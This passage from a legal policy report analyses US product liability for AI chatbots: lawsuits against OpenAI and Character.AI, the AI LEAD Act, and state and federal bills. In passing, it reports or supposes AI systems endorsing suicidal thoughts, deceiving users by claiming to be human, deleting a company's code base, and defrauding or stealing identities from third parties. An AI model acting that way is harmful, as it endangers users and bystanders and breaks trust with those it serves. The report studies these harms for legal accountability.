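The dispute has moved on to OpenAI and other companies. The Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with other California suits over ChatGPT. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In March 2026, the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) still described it as unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to language models.

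Defendants have not conceded that a chatbot is a product. In May 2026 Google asked a California court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, as reported in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The free-speech defense has also come up again in a Florida federal court, where the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting is suing OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

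Some plaintiffs have avoided the product question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, though SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats the status of those features under product liability law as unsettled. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and a state can prove deception without proving that ChatGPT is a product.

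### Would the 2024 framework have covered Character.AI?

The Center published its framework about a month before Garcia sued, but its case study doesn't apply the framework to Character.AI. Under the framework's definitions, the app would probably not have counted as inherently dangerous AI, though this is an inference and not the Center's own position.

The capability test fits the app poorly. The app's model may well have been large enough, and a lawyer could argue that simulating romance for millions of teenagers seriously threatens public health. But a judge who read "public health" alongside the definition's examples, such as cyberattacks and evading human control, would be unlikely to agree. A Character that insists it is human is deceiving a user, which is very different from escaping its developer's control.

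Operation in medical devices is the closest of the six high-risk uses to Sewell's case, because he also talked to a Character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. If a court accepted that a chatbot offering therapy is a medical device, the developer might owe a duty of care for the whole system. But Sewell mainly used the *Game of Thrones* Characters, and the company could argue that users understood the therapist as role-play. A developer might also foresee that someone would create a Character to sway voters, which is another listed use. If foreseeability were enough, the list would cover almost any chatbot.

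Congress could close the gap by adding a seventh use, such as simulating a personal relationship with a child. Garcia might not have gained much from this change, because she had already pleaded strict liability, whereas the framework would have required her to prove that the app was unreasonably unsafe. It would mainly have helped her by settling in advance that product liability applies to the app. The defendants could still have raised the free-speech defense, because a law defining a chatbot as a product cannot override the First Amendment.

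## The AI LEAD Act and the state liability bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937. The bill would classify AI systems as products, settling by statute a question that Judge Conway had to work out from precedent. It would also let injured people sue in federal court. The senators introduced it shortly after a Judiciary subcommittee heard from three parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots, including Megan Garcia. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child.

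### Who could sue, and over what

The bill covers nearly any software that can make or assist a prediction, recommendation or decision, whether it uses machine learning or a fixed formula. This would include ChatGPT and Character.AI, as well as a spreadsheet that recommends when a shop should reorder paper.

Under the bill, harm includes injury, death, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer could therefore recover damages, even though they might have no claim under ordinary negligence law. Harm also includes a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes about product liability litigation, asks what that means and how anyone would prove it. The sponsors may have had in mind changes like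 those Garcia described in her son, but the bill doesn't define the phrase.

The U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue for damages, court orders and legal fees. Only the U.S. Attorney General could seek civil penalties. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help a patient who learns only years later that software denied her treatment. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18.

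The bill's headings describe liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue does not mention companies. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Furlong gives the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's entire code base, and that company might have no claim under the bill as it stands.

Deployers would be liable as if they were a system's developer if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That protects victims when the developer can't be made to pay, but anyone who uses an AI system counts as a deployer. Read literally, the rule could make a small clinic pay for a bankrupt developer's mistakes. The clinic could then seek repayment from the developer, but it might recover little.

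### Four grounds of liability

A claimant would have to prove one of the following, and that it caused her harm:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific promise or description the developer gave.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer had been.

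A claimant alleging defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A developer accused of failing to warn can argue that the danger was too obvious to need a warning, but the court would presume that it was not obvious to a child.

Much of this wording follows the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, an influential summary of what courts do. One passage, also based on the restatement, lets a jury infer a design defect without proof of a specific flaw if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not come solely from other causes. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction. Lanphear doubts that anyone can say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, because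 its behavior depends on its training, its guardrails and the prompt. That is a serious problem in a case about a questionable insurance decision, but it matters less when a chatbot urges a child toward suicide, because that is clearly not normal operation.

The fourth ground is strict liability, and its wording goes back to the Institute's 1965 restatement. If a safer design for the system that decides on health care would prevent $12 million of harm a year but cost $14 million, the developer should win under the 2024 framework or the bill's first ground, because the redesign costs more than it saves. Under the fourth ground, a patient could still argue that the system was unreasonably dangerous.

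Her chances would depend on whether she still had to prove a reasonable alternative design. The bill requires this when a claimant alleges that a system is unreasonably dangerous because of its design. That wording resembles the fourth ground, but the clause refers only to the first. Strict liability would add little if courts applied the requirement to both grounds. Otherwise, plaintiffs' lawyers would have good reason to argue the fourth ground first. Lanphear makes a related complaint that the sponsors put every kind of defect into one category without explaining what a software defect is.

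NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects to strict liability for outputs that developers cannot predict. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not escape liability by showing that nobody intended the harmful behavior. The objection has more force against the fourth ground, which requires only that the use or misuse be foreseeable, than against the first two, which require that the risk be foreseeable. A supporter might reply that the soda bottler had to pay even though it could not predict which bottle would explode. But a bottler could estimate how many would explode and set its prices accordingly. A developer can do that for a known error rate, though hardly for a kind of failure it has never seen.

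*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the broader argument that the AI LEAD Act would lead companies to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools, which would hurt American dominance in AI. The article makes the same argument against a second Hawley bill from that week, which would require developers to get Energy Department approval before deploying advanced systems and fine violators $1 million a day. That bill would impose a much heavier burden than the AI LEAD Act as Reason describes it, under which companies would pay for injuries that reasonable care would have prevented. The article doesn't mention the Act's strict liability ground, which would have helped its argument.

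The sponsors answer that companies would remain free to innovate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that the bill does not prescribe steps for developers to take. Vered Horesh of Bria AI, an AI company that endorsed the bill, seems to want such prescriptions. Horesh sees the bill's greatest value in "clear, transparent standards for responsible development", but it contains hardly any standards.

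### Waivers, earlier injuries and state law

Companies often use their terms of service to send disputes to private arbitration or rule out class actions. The bill would void terms that waive a claimant's rights, block access to a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The same rule would apply to a developer's contracts with deployers. Congress can do this more easily than the states because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that restrict arbitration.

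The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg see due process and fairness concerns (*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, National Law Review, 2025). Congress can usually apply a civil law to past conduct if it says so clearly and has a rational purpose, so the fairness objection is probably the stronger one. It has less force for the first two grounds for liability, since developers already owed reasonable care under state law, than for strict liability and the new kinds of harm, which a developer could not have taken into account when it released its system. The sponsors would have to defend this provision as compensation for victims rather than as an incentive for safety, because a new law cannot make an old design safer.

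The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Earlier that month, as Lyons reports, Senator Ted Cruz had renewed his call for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, citing a growing patchwork of rules. The Act would leave those differing rules in place and add a federal minimum, which is in tension with the promise of more predictable outcomes for businesses in the bill's findings. Carlton says in the podcast that companies have "weaponized" the patchwork argument to stop regulation altogether, while Furlong wants state laws as well as a federal standard.

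The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, where PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still placed it in June 2026. In August, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* listed it only as introduced. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, which is also when Durbin retires from the Senate. Lanphear and Reason both thought it unlikely to pass as written.

### How it differs from the 2024 framework

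| | 2024 framework | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Dual-use foundation models and six high-risk uses | Almost any software that predicts, recommends or decides |
| Fault | Reasonable care in design and warnings | The same, plus liability without carelessness for broken warranties and defective systems |
| Following safety rules | Creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Helps the developer but never settles the case; a violation counts as a defect |
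| Duties before release | Testing and a public AI Data Sheet | None, except that foreign developers must name a US agent |
| Private lawsuits | People and companies, against developers | Individuals and classes, against developers and some deployers |
| Public enforcement | Attorney General and Department of Commerce | U.S. and state attorneys general |

The broader scope covers Character.AI, which the 2024 framework probably would have left out. The drawback is that the bill applies the same rules to trivial software as to the riskiest models, although a harmless spreadsheet would rarely give anyone a reason to sue.

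Lanphear calls the rule on violations "biased" and more aggressive than the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which only presumes a defect when a company breaks safety rules. But the rule also follows the 1998 restatement, so makers of other products already face much the same one in many states. It would have limited effect at first, because there are few AI safety laws to violate.

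The bill would protect a careful developer less than the 2024 framework would. The developer's test records would help it show reasonable care, but reasonable care is no defense on the fourth ground. The bill relies only on the threat of lawsuits to make developers test.

### The Center's part

In its statement *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, the Center commends the senators and looks forward to "working further" with them. The phrase suggests earlier contact, but the Center doesn't claim to have helped draft the bill. The Center is not among the twelve organizations that the sponsors' announcement lists as endorsing the bill, though the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, is.

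The Center may have had more influence through the lawsuits. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified at the hearing. Sasha Fegan, the executive producer of the Center's podcast, says the group worked on both families' cases. The bill's findings cite teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. The Center helped with cases that gave the senators their main examples, though the parents might well have testified without it.

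The bill's wording is weaker evidence of the Center's influence. The bill and the Center's 2024 framework both define a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. Senate staff may have copied the Center, or both may have borrowed from earlier bills. The senators departed from the framework on strict liability and the presumption.

The Center also cites 2024 Senate testimony by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, as a sign of momentum. This shows that the Center welcomed their testimony, but it isn't evidence that the Center influenced the witnesses.

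The Center's more recent publications are less specific than the 2024 framework. *The AI Roadmap*, from 2026, sets out seven principles for building and governing AI, the second of which is that AI companies owe the public a duty of care. The *AI Legislative Guide* advises lawmakers to define AI as a product and create a duty to protect customers "and the public at large" from foreseeable risks. The duty in the 2024 framework was to consumers and users, so the new wording would better protect a patient whose insurer uses AI. The guide says Americans don't need "vast, complicated regulation", but it also recommends mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. It says the Center supports legislation and talks with lawmakers, but doesn't name any bills.

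### Liability bills in the states

The clearest sign of the Center's influence in the states comes from the Transparency Coalition, a group that lobbies for AI laws. When the group made liability a legislative priority, it described the 2024 framework and listed it first among its resources (Transparency Coalition, 2025). Its *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025) relays a news report that named the two groups as champions of the approach.

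By March 12, 2025, legislators in 10 states had filed 11 liability bills, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) evidently used a narrower definition, since it classifies 2.5 percent of 210 bills affecting industry, or about five, as liability bills. The wider trend that year was against such bills. The Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) finds that lawmakers moved from sweeping frameworks toward narrower rules based on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the same shift in bills on the most advanced models and attributes it partly to the controversy over California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The leading bills in California, New York and Michigan would instead require large developers to publish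 their safety protocols. Legislators were thus more willing to adopt the Center's disclosure proposals than its liability proposals.

Two Illinois bills from 2026 take different approaches. H.B. 5044 declares chatbots to be products and is based on a model bill by the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) reused language from existing laws and bills and tried to draft a bill that would survive a constitutional challenge. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire and reports endorsements from more than 70 organizations.

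If H.B. 5044 were in force and an Illinois family sued over a death like Sewell's, the company could no longer argue, as Character Technologies did, that its chatbot was a service, and the judge would turn directly to whether the design was defective. The family would still have to prove that a defect, such as a missing age check, had caused the death, and the company could still raise the First Amendment. A small companion app would be covered even if its model were far too weak to count as a dual-use foundation model. But the declaration would not help a patient whose insurer's software wrongly denied her treatment, because that software is not a chatbot.

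She would do better under the other bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which applies to AI systems in general. According to its synopsis, the bill allows suits over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties, the first three grounds of the AI LEAD Act, but does not include strict liability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers only general-purpose models that could kill people, cause severe psychological harm or disrupt critical infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it could prove that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and thereby caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify as such an alteration, so the original developer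 would usually remain responsible, alongside anyone else who contributed to the harm.

Judges would apply their state's existing tests for a defect, but would also have to consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model and how thoroughly the developer had secured and tested it. The developer would have to keep its test results and logs for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. This penalty gives developers a reason to look for dangers, as does the 2024 framework, which rewards them for documenting their tests.

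The model bill also handles retroactivity more fairly than the AI LEAD Act does. It would apply to models already on the market, but only for harm that occurred after it took effect, 90 days after enactment. That delay would give developers time to fix or withdraw a dangerous model.

### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Center uses "duty of care" to mean a duty that injured people can enforce in court, whereas a government official would enforce the one in the senators' bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the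 draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that provision could nullify state liability bills like those in Illinois.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

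*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on the most advanced AI that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. If Congress passed one of them together with the AI LEAD Act, a system whose developer broke the new safety rules could automatically count as defective in court.

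The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, combines regulation with liability. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help the bystanders central to Weil's argument, such as people whose identities an AI agent steals. It would probably do less for a parent like Garcia, because her son used the app and was not a third party.
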